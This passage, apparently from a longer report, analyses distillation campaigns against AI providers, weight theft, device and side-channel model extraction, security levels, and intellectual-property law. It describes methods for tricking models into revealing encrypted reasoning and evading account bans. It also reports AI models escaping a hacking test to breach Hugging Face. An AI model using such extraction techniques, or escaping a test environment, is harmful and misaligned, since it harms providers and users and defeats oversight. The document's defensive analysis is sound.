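|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (GLM) | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | – | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
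| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | – | no count |

The periods differ too much to rank the developers by these figures, and an exchange is not necessarily a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Over one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

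SenseTime allegedly paid data vendors for transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. This is probably the hardest route for a provider to block, because ordinary users wrote the prompts for their own purposes.

OpenAI's 30 September account, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, describes a narrower effort to obtain hidden reasoning. Encryption hides the reasoning trace from the customer, but the model can still read it. The operators manipulated the model into repeating the trace in a form they could see, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database.

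On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI observed 16,000 requests of this kind from more than 4,000 users. It then found related activity among more than 15,000 users and said it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but did not know whether a single actor was behind all of it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence for naming Moonshot. OpenAI also did not say how many of the requests succeeded.

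The evidence that the weakness was real is stronger. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes a paper from August in which independent researchers recovered encrypted reasoning from the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They ran their tests in early July, and the attacks no longer worked after the providers acknowledged their report. These results make the companies' accounts technically plausible, but they cannot show who else used the method.

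The accused companies have said little publicly about the details. Moonshot denied in July, before the September disclosures, that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters when Anthropic cited it again in October in connection with the GLM-5.3 model. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected similar allegations by the US government on 9 September, saying they had no factual or legal basis and calling distillation a widely used, neutral technique.

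Anthropic agrees that distillation is widespread and often legitimate, since developers routinely make smaller models from their own larger ones. American companies have also distilled each other's models. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, at least to some extent. The companies object to copying without permission and through false accounts. Whether that is unlawful is a separate question.

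### The defences and their price

Banning accounts one at a time did not work well. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours, and when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them. It also asks some users to prove their identity. Copiers often abused the programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, so Anthropic has tightened its checks on applicants, which also burdens honest ones.

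Protecting the reasoning imposes a different burden, mainly on software developers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could get Claude to print its encrypted reasoning by editing the preceding conversation. The service now returns an error if the earlier messages, instructions or tools have changed. On some models, only the account that created a reasoning trace, or one linked to it, can reuse it.

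Many legitimate programs also edit conversations. During a long task, a program may summarise old messages to save space or give the model new tools. Developers must either rewrite these programs or let the service discard the affected reasoning. Without that reasoning, the model may produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Anthropic offers replacement features and points out that unchanged conversations are cheaper to process. People who use its own applications don't have to do anything.

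Anthropic applied the restriction on four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. This spared existing customers, and Anthropic says it saw the most abuse from new accounts. But it also says proxy services use credentials stolen from legitimate companies, and the restriction would not apply if the stolen credentials belonged to an older account. The two later models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, do not exempt older accounts.

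Anthropic also uses classifiers trained to recognise extraction attempts, and claims that they wrongly flag less than 0.1% of legitimate use. If this is a share of requests, a developer who sends a million honest requests would have up to 1,000 refused. The filter for the bird classifier would have refused 70,000. Still, a refusal in the middle of an automated task may do much more harm than leaving one question unanswered.

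Clubic reports that since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged some customers for certain blocked requests, even when Claude produces no answer, to make repeated probing expensive. Innocent customers can therefore be charged when the classifier blocks their requests by mistake. The charge probably does less to deter a copier who pays with a stolen card.

The provider also loses revenue. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic to stop distillation. This lost revenue counts towards C, the cost of the defence, although some of it would have been worthless because the payments were fraudulent.

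### What the defences achieved

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that the new methods had cut the data copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The figure refers to reasoning tokens. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic said that copiers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer of them than before. The company also called the safety system roughly as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to build biological weapons.

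Anthropic made these measurements itself, on its own platform. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that internal and external teams tested the classifiers, but that the results are not an independent audit. A provider can count only the extraction it detects, so undetected copying would make the defence look better than it is. The measure also omits ordinary answers, which remain useful for training, and anything copiers collect from other providers. Anthropic admits that it does not know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

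It is also unclear how much a 90% reduction would hurt a large copier. If it applied to all of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges, about 15 million would remain, and a 99% reduction would leave 1.5 million. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had harvested. If so, some copiers could lose most of their data and still have enough. A better test would compare the skills of a student model trained on the data available before the new defences with those of one trained on the data available after them.

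OpenAI reports a more controlled internal test, in which automated attackers that adapted to the defences tried to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. At those rates, 16,000 attempts would yield about 8,640 reasoning traces from the first model and 32 from the second. Because OpenAI changed both the model and the safeguards, the test does not separate their effects. Human attackers may also find methods that the automated ones missed.

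Copiers can also switch to a less protected model. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Anthropic's Fable model and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because Zhipu's staff judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker. A defence is less useful when copiers can switch, unless it protects something that only one model does well.

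### How much distillation contributes

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, considered the February accusations in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The open model Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens in a stage of training where developers can use such data. Lambert accepted that the Moonshot and MiniMax total could meaningfully improve a model, but did not think it was crucial to what these companies' models could do after training.

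He argues in part that the data is hard to use well. Answers from a stronger model sometimes make the student worse, and finding out which ones help takes research. He also argues that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning at scale, which requires the student's own attempts. Generating these attempts takes most of the computing power, and another model's attempts can't replace them.

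The September figures undermine his verdict on DeepSeek, since its alleged 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks are about 80 times the February total. His point about reinforcement learning is stronger, but only partly right. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build environments for reinforcement learning, and that Zhipu used it to write tasks and judge other models' outputs. This help can make a student model's own attempts more productive. It also makes distillation harder to define, because a programmer who asks Claude to write training software is using it much as any other customer would.

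Sokhansanj, a legal commentator, was more agnostic, arguing in July in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) that policymakers did not know enough about how much distillation contributes. He observed that DeepSeek was among China's strongest developers despite having far fewer reported exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax. This was weak evidence even then, because the counts covered only exchanges that one American provider had detected. He also saw no evidence that copiers were obtaining full hidden reasoning, but disclosures in August and September have since provided some.

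The copiers' behaviour suggests that they value the data. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude model's release. Another developer allegedly tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find which would reveal reasoning. But the data may be worth this effort because it is cheap. Lambert points out that Chinese developers are short of chips, and that buying answers from a commercial model is an easy way to get more computing power. The developers might have been able to produce much of the same data themselves, but later and at greater expense.

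This affects the size of L. If distillation gives a competitor a skill it could not otherwise have developed, the original model's owner may lose customers for as long as that skill is in demand. If it only saves the competitor three months, the owner's advantage is weaker for those three months. None of the disclosures gives a monetary value for either loss.

OpenAI researchers tested how much more cybersecurity skill a student model gains from exact reasoning traces than from what users can normally see, including final answers and summaries of the reasoning. They started each training run from the same student model. Such a study can measure how much the traces help that student, but it cannot establish how much of Kimi's or Qwen's ability came from distillation. That would require retraining those models without the copied data, which only their developers could readily do.

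Distillation probably sped up work on the specific skills the campaigns targeted, such as programming and tool use, which a developer without its own training methods might otherwise take a long time to build. How much it helped is much less certain. The number of exchanges shows how hard a developer tried to copy a model, but is a poor guide to how much the developer learned.

### Whether copies lack safeguards

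Anthropic and OpenAI argue that distillation is dangerous because a copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. This is partly true because some safeguards are separate from the model. Providers usually run classifiers that block harmful requests and have staff investigate suspicious accounts. A copy trained on the model's answers cannot learn these safeguards.

A student model can learn the original model's tendency to refuse, because refusals are outputs it can imitate. This depends on whether the copier includes refusals in the training data, and a copier who wants useful answers has a reason to remove them. In February, Anthropic said that copies were unlikely to retain the safeguards. By September, it said that the safeguards do not transfer when an unauthorised developer distils its models, but its report contains no test results to support this stronger claim.

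The safety of a distilled copy depends largely on what its developer does after the distillation. A copy without the original's safeguards may still have others, since its developer can train it to refuse requests and put classifiers around it. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored topics. DeepSeek was evidently willing to restrict its models, though for purposes quite different from preventing cyberattacks.

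OpenAI also argues that a student model trained on harmless programming work may learn skills that are useful for attacking computers. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible, since better general reasoning helps with most tasks. But Anthropic's report does not give the size of the effect or explain how the researchers measured it, so it is hard to tell whether the improvement would matter to an attacker.

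Even a large effect would not settle the matter, because existing public models may already offer the same help. Sokhansanj wanted the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study this question of marginal risk, as well as whether distillation strips away safeguards. The companies' disclosures mostly do not cover marginal risk.

The commercial harm from distillation depends on whether the copy is good enough to take customers from the original, not on whether it is dangerous. Anthropic could therefore be right to spend heavily on protecting its revenue even if the security argument turned out to be weak. The public has less reason to accept restrictions that only protect revenue, since it also benefits from cheaper competing models.

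A third group, the users of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi, may have been harmed more directly. Anthropic says these companies fed Claude their users' conversations, which included names, email addresses and company data. If so, those users lost some privacy regardless of how much the student models learned.

The two main harms, lost revenue and security risk, also call for different measures of success. A company protecting its revenue can judge a defence by whether competitors still catch up with the skills its customers pay for. A defence reduces the security risk only if it keeps the copier from getting the dangerous skill at all, including from other companies' models. By that measure, Zhipu's alleged switch from Fable to less protected models counts as a failure of defence, even though Fable's safeguards did what Anthropic wanted.

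## Theft of the weights themselves

Extraction produces an imitation that may lack some of the original model's abilities, but a thief who takes the weights has the model itself. The thief can train it further, for instance to stop it refusing harmful requests, and run it where the provider's classifiers and account bans have no effect. Once copies have spread, nobody can recall them.

A thief also avoids the cost of training the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1,000 would buy a thief at least 200 million tokens. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, meaning how the weights fit together, but may be able to work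 that out from the weights.

Stolen weights lose commercial value over time because an equivalent model becomes cheaper to train, so a thief saves the most by stealing a new model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that took $80 million of computing to train could be matched for $10 million two years later, even if chips got no cheaper.

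### Routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, based on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts. Most would work just as well against any other valuable file.

An intruder can break in over the network by exploiting a software flaw, using a stolen password or finding a misconfigured server. The flaw can be an old one, and it can be on a machine the company doesn't own. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and the fix for it was more than two years old. An intruder may also find a forgotten copy of the weights that is less well protected than the main one.

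Attackers can also bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an accomplice hired. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Attackers can also get in through suppliers, because a developer runs other companies' code and equipment and gives some of those companies access to its information. Physical attacks range from armed break-ins to planting a device, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

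Protecting one route does not make up for weakness in another, so a developer could spend millions on network security and still lose its weights from a laptop. According to *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, though the speaker expects this to become rarer.

Large weights help the defender because they take longer to copy. A frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, can take up terabytes of storage. If hardware limits the data leaving the machines that hold a one-terabyte model to one megabyte a second, copying the model out takes more than 11 days. The same limit allows roughly 170,000 English words a second, which is enough for many services. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate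 use.

No such limit protects the methods used to train a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an employee can give away a valuable technique in a brief conversation. An attacker who can't get the weights may therefore steal the methods instead, though building a model with them still takes data and computing power.

### Five levels of security

RAND defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should usually stop. Each level includes all the measures of the lower levels. The operation sizes below are upper limits.

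| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Size of their operation | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Software that lets staff use weights but makes copying hard |
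| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production |

Insiders fit awkwardly in SL3 because they have much less money and expertise than a criminal group but already have access that the group would have to gain. RAND places both in SL3 because stopping either takes a similar investment, although some of the measures differ.

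A state that has already built hacking tools and recruited staff can reuse them, so one more operation may cost it far less than the budgets in the table suggest. The budgets therefore do not show how valuable a model has to be before a state will try to steal it. A developer that compares the full price of breaking in with the value of its model will underestimate this attacker.

The levels also rest on the judgement of experts, who largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but agreed much less on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some experts said a model could not be secure unless the number of people with access to its weights fell to perhaps a few dozen, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

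### What developers promise

It is hard to tell where developers stand on this scale. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk says that developers' actual levels are not public. Their safety policies show the levels they aim for, which may differ from the levels they have achieved.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for two kinds of model: those that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations on its own. It promises protections at least as strong as its existing standard, ASL-3, for models that reach the weapons threshold, and plans ambitious projects to find ways of resisting the world's best-resourced attackers for models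 that reach the research threshold.

Anthropic's ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but it requires less in one respect. SL3 covers insider threats. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop, according to the policy's list of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

The controls Anthropic planned for ASL-3 in October 2024 would still make many insider thefts harder. Staff would get only temporary access to the weights, after giving a reason and getting approval, and researchers would have tools that did not expose the weights directly. The company also planned to put fake weights in its systems, so that any attempt to access them would reveal an intrusion.

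RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its later report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, proposes a data centre design that would achieve it. The design uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and components whose correctness engineers have checked mathematically. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software. Another group has published a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a set of requirements meant to leave developers as productive as possible. Lost productivity is probably the main obstacle, because the experts RAND consulted disagreed most about measures that would slow staff down or hinder collaboration.

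### Known leaks

The best-known leak, of Meta's LLaMA language models, did not require a break-in. Meta began giving the weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had put them online for anyone to download. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that one of its models had also leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

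In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders. Once weights are shared this way, a single careless or disloyal recipient can make them public. If 100 recipients each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 63%.

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The most skilled intruders often go unnoticed for years, and because they copy the weights, the developer has no missing file to notice. The lack of public cases therefore doesn't justify setting p0 at zero.

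The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, suggests that attacks may also be getting cheaper. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* describes how OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape from a test of their hacking skills, then combined other flaws with stolen credentials to reach Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face reported that the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials. RAND categorizes attackers by their staff and budgets, but if AI systems can do more of the work, a small group may be able to mount an operation that used to need a large one.

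### Models on phones and other devices

Atrey, Sinha and colleagues (2023) point out in *SODA* that owners who want to keep their weights secret still have good reasons to ship a model inside an app. The model responds faster, works offline, keeps the user's data on the device and saves the owner the cost of running a server.

Some developers include the model in the app as an ordinary file in a standard format, which a user can find and copy. Others build it into the app's compiled code or encrypt the file. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but the app has to decrypt them before using them, and the device's owner may then be able to find the decrypted weights in memory.

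Sun and colleagues (2021) measured how well apps protected their models in *Mind Your Weight(s)*. They examined 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese app markets and found 1,468 that used machine learning, 41% of which did not protect their models. They recovered models from 66% of the protected apps they attacked, using fairly simple methods to inspect the apps as they ran. These figures describe apps from more than five years ago, but an app today still has to decrypt an encrypted model to run it.

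Even an attacker who never gets the weights can learn valuable information from a model on their own device, because nobody limits their queries. Atrey and colleagues give the example of a bank whose app chooses credit card offers for each customer. The bank wants to keep secret which offers exist and who gets them, but a user can discover both by running the model on made-up customer data.

The researchers tested a simple version of this attack on models that recognised handwritten digits or physical activities such as walking and sitting. They sent each model 100 random inputs and counted how many of its possible answers it returned. Neural networks and logistic regressions returned at least 90% of their possible answers. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, returned 66% of the activities and 30% of the digits.

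Hiding the model's internals only delayed this attack, and the delay was too short to stop anybody. When the attacker could not see which of the app's collected data the model used, the attack took up to 199 times as long. For the neural network, the time rose from 0.09 seconds to about 18 seconds.

Atrey and colleagues therefore built a detector that looks for suspicious patterns of use over time. It identified hostile use with 89% accuracy in fewer than 50 queries and barely slowed the app. However, they assumed that the attacker could not inspect the device's memory, even though attackers can get at an encrypted model that way. Anyone who extracts the weights from the app can run them without the detector.

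### Enclaves and side channels

A secure enclave can protect weights while a model is running. It is an area of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read, even if an attacker controls the operating system. The owner releases the decryption key only after the hardware proves that the enclave is running the approved software. The weights are then readable only inside the enclave. An owner who has fine-tuned a public model might protect only the parts that fine-tuning changed.

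Confidential computing uses this kind of hardware to protect data during computation, and RAND includes it in SL4. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it would be a major improvement for weight security. In mid-2024, RAND considered it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production. Confidential computing offers no protection against extraction, because an enclave still has to return the model's answers.

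Enclaves can also leak information through side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as its timing, power use or effect on shared memory. For example, an attacker's app may share a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, with the model. By timing the app's access to the cache, the attacker can infer the sizes of the model's calculations, and from these work out the model's architecture and the size of its input images.

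Lee, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Extraction of Deep Learning Models via Side-Channel Attacks on Edge/Endpoint Devices*, tested how much such details help someone copy a model. The traces did not reveal the weights, so the researchers had to train a copy on the model's answers, mostly with the Knockoff nets attack. They built copies for four image sizes, and in 44 of 48 comparisons the most accurate copy used the same size as the original.

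Knowing the image size a model takes could make a copy much more accurate. For a classifier of indoor scenes that took images of 32 by 32 pixels, a copy designed for the same size reached 88% of the original's accuracy. A copy designed for 224 by 224 pixels reached only 16% in the more realistic of two tests. An attacker who knew the size sometimes did better with 30,000 queries than one who guessed wrong did with 90,000. Knowing the exact architecture usually mattered less.

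These results suggest that an owner worried about side channels should start by hiding the image size, rather than try to conceal every detail of the model. The benefit may be smaller than the results imply, because an attacker who can train several copies could try the common sizes and keep the copy that best matches the original.

### Two owners, two levels

A chain of 20 shops might train a model to forecast its weekly sales. The model learned from the chain's own records, so it is of little use to anyone else. If a theft would cost the chain $20,000 and has a 2% chance of happening in a year, the expected loss is $400 a year, and even a perfect defence is worth no more than that. Basic SL1 measures are still sensible because the chain already needs them for its customer records and they protect the model at almost no extra cost, but an insider threat programme just for the model would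 waste money.

The developer of a frontier model can choose a level by checking whether each one is worth its additional cost over the one below. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business and the public another $30 billion through misuse. These figures, like the probabilities and costs in the table, are invented.

| Step | Yearly chance of theft | Added cost, including slower research | Loss prevented for the developer | Loss prevented for everyone |
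|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 to SL3 | Falls from 5% to 2% | $40 million | $60 million | $960 million |
| SL3 to SL4 | Falls from 2% to 1% | $150 million | $20 million | $320 million |

The developer gains from moving to SL3 but would lose $130 million a year by moving on to SL4, even though society as a whole would gain $170 million. Adopting SL4 therefore requires either a regulator to mandate it or a developer willing to spend against its commercial interest.

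Anthropic has a different reason for not promising SL4 on its own. An earlier version of its policy committed it, in Anthropic's words, not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other developers match them, because it could otherwise fall behind less careful competitors.

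This argument has some force when a state can steal an equivalent model from another developer. If two developers have equally dangerous models and only one moves to SL4, a state can steal the other's, so the first developer spends $150 million a year and prevents little of the $30 billion in public harm. But the argument is a poor excuse for a developer with a clear lead, because no one else has equivalent weights to steal.

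The figures for SL4 are also the least certain, because the experts disagreed widely about what it takes to stop a state. RAND warns that some of the measures may take years to put in place, so a developer that expects to need them has to start before better estimates are available and before its models are dangerous enough to justify the cost.

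## Protecting models as intellectual property

Technical defences make a model harder to copy. Intellectual property rights mostly help after a model has been copied, by letting the owner sue, although the prospect of a lawsuit may deter some copiers. To win, the owner has to show that the law gives them a right in the model and that the accused model came from theirs, both of which can be difficult.

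### The incentive argument

The usual argument for intellectual property rights in models is that training a good model is expensive and copying one is cheap, so if nobody punishes copying, developers earn less and have less reason to train new models. Legal protection restores that incentive, which its supporters consider worth the burden on everyone else. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports similar reasoning from a sponsor of an October bill in the US Congress, who said that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

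The first premise is true of frontier models, which can cost $100 million or more to train, but not of the shop chain's sales forecaster. Published costs can also be misleading. DeepSeek's often-quoted figure of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of data acquired through distillation, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI.

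Copying a model is cheap for someone who steals its weights, but distillation is more limited. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for computing power. Still, a copier can reuse a model's answers many times. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model.

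The third premise is harder to test, because copying can reduce a developer's profit without making training unprofitable. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and stays in use for two years. It earns $15 million a month until a rival matches it. After that it earns $3 million a month if some customers stay, or nothing if they all leave. (These figures are invented.)

| Months before a rival matches the model | Total earnings if some customers stay | Total earnings if all customers leave |
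|---|---|---|
| 8 | $168 million | $120 million |
| 3 | $108 million | $45 million |
| 2 | $96 million | $30 million |

If copying shortens a developer's lead from eight months to three, the developer loses a lot of money, but it would give up training only if all its customers left. The incentive argument therefore depends heavily on why customers stay.

Customers may stay with a provider for reasons a copier can't easily reproduce, such as private data, reliable service or enough computing power to answer everyone quickly. Some companies profit from models they give away. A cloud company can charge for running a free model, and a chip maker can sell the hardware it runs on. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep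 their main models closed.

The closed developers reply that a company that mainly sells access to its model has no other business to fall back on, and that a copier who publishes the result undercuts the company that paid for the research. Anthropic also argues that, by copying, competitors can acquire powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and cost needed to develop them independently. A lead in computing power protects a developer less than it seems to, because a copier benefits from the developer's chips each time it buys an answer from the model.

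American developers nevertheless kept investing hundreds of billions of dollars while the campaigns were under way, so distillation probably has not destroyed the incentive to train models, though they might have invested more without it. Copying may also discourage research by the copiers. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle innovation and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

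The last premise, that protection does more good than harm, depends on the kind of protection. Punishing people who steal weights does little harm to honest researchers. A broad right to stop others learning from a model's answers would do more harm, because developers build on one another's work and customers benefit when rivals catch up. Such a right could also outlast its purpose, because secrets and contractual bans, unlike patents and copyrights, need not expire.

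### Developers who copied others

Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* raises the objection that the developers who complain about copying trained their own models on other people's work without permission. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over its use of more than seven million pirated books. OpenAI faces 12 copyright cases in New York. American developers also use Chinese models to train their own. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

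The developers' best reply is that copying works to train a model and copying a model by distillation have different purposes. In a 2023 submission to the US Copyright Office, Anthropic argued that training analyses statistical relationships between words and concepts, and does not prevent the sale of the original works. On this view, distilling Claude produces a competitor to the original, which training on a novel does not. A US trial judge made a similar distinction in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025). Ross had used summaries of court decisions from the Westlaw database to train a competing legal research tool. The judge rejected its fair use defence partly because it meant to compete with Westlaw, and Ross appealed.

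This distinction has some merit, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Publishers argue that chatbots' answers compete with their work, and a different purpose does not excuse the use of pirated copies. In 2025, the judge in the case over the pirated books ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirate sites was not. Anthropic has also argued that it could not license enough text to train a model like Claude at any price. A distiller could make a similar argument about a developer that refuses to sell it a licence.

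Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their own use of other people's work differed from what DeepSeek and others had done, and had received no answer by publication. The companies' inconsistency does not refute the argument that unpaid copying discourages people from making things, but if that argument is right, authors have the same claim to protection as AI companies.

### Trade secrets

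*Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a law review article, lists four elements of a trade secret under US law. It must be information, it must have actual or potential economic value, others who could profit from it must not generally know it or be able to discover it by proper means, and its owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive has similar requirements.

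Private weights fit the definition of a trade secret well. Written Description (2025), a law blog, quotes two lawyers who observe that the US Defend Trade Secrets Act does not require a human creator, so weights can qualify even though training produced them. Secrecy is a bigger problem for a model that the public can use. The blog says that information anyone can get through simple prompting has arguably not been reasonably protected, although courts give considerable weight to precautions such as password-protected accounts.

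Trade secret law does not stop competitors from discovering the same thing independently or through reverse engineering, which the law firm Troutman (2025) describes as lawfully buying a product, taking it apart and working out how to rebuild it. The Act does not count reverse engineering as an "improper means" of acquiring a secret, but it does count theft, bribery, misrepresentation and electronic espionage. Breaking into a server to take a model's weights is plainly improper, but it is less clear whether the same is true of paying for a model's answers and training another model on them.

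*When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that reverse engineering is for people who own a product outright, while an API customer only has permission to use the answers under stated conditions, which usually forbid training a competitor. A copier's fake accounts and disguised locations, it says, also look like misrepresentation. But *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, from another law firm, Beck Reed Riden, calls it an open question whether breaking those conditions turns reverse engineering into misappropriation.

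The closest precedent may be *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), which concerned a website of insurance quotes. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a US appeals court held that taking enough of them might still amount to taking the secret database behind them. In 2024 the same court upheld a finding that the defendants had acquired the secret improperly.

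An AI company could similarly argue that each answer is harmless but millions reveal the model. The analogy is imperfect because Compulife's quotes came straight from its database, while Claude's answers are not stored in its weights. A claim over hidden reasoning may be stronger, because the copier has to get around the provider's encryption. In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, filed in February 2025, an American company accused a Canadian one of misappropriating trade secrets by extracting data from its AI system. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) predicted that the case would test the question. As of June 2026, however, courts had not explicitly decided whether distillation violates the Act, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

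The EU directive is clearer about the role of contracts. It allows people to study or test a product lawfully in their possession if no valid duty limits how they may acquire the secret. A terms-of-service ban on extraction might count as such a duty if it is valid under national law.

The great weakness of relying on secrecy is that protection ends once a model's weights are generally known. An owner who publishes them deliberately ends it at once. If the model is stolen and leaked, the owner can still sue the thief, and may be able to sue others who knew that it was stolen. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) therefore go a little too far when they write, in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, that the law cannot protect ownership of a model once it has leaked.

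### Copyright in weights

Copyright would not depend on secrecy, but it may not cover weights. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a work needs some creativity and that effort alone does not qualify it for copyright. This undercuts the incentive argument, which is based on how much effort training takes. The US Copyright Office refused to register an image because the application named a machine as its only author, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The EU's Court of Justice also requires a work to be the author's own intellectual creation.

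Developers choose the training data, design the model and adjust its behaviour. These choices shape the training process, which copyright does not protect, and nobody chooses the value of a particular weight. Developers can compare themselves to photographers, who own their pictures although a camera records them, but a photographer can see the scene and compose it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) concludes that weights and outputs are largely not copyrightable.

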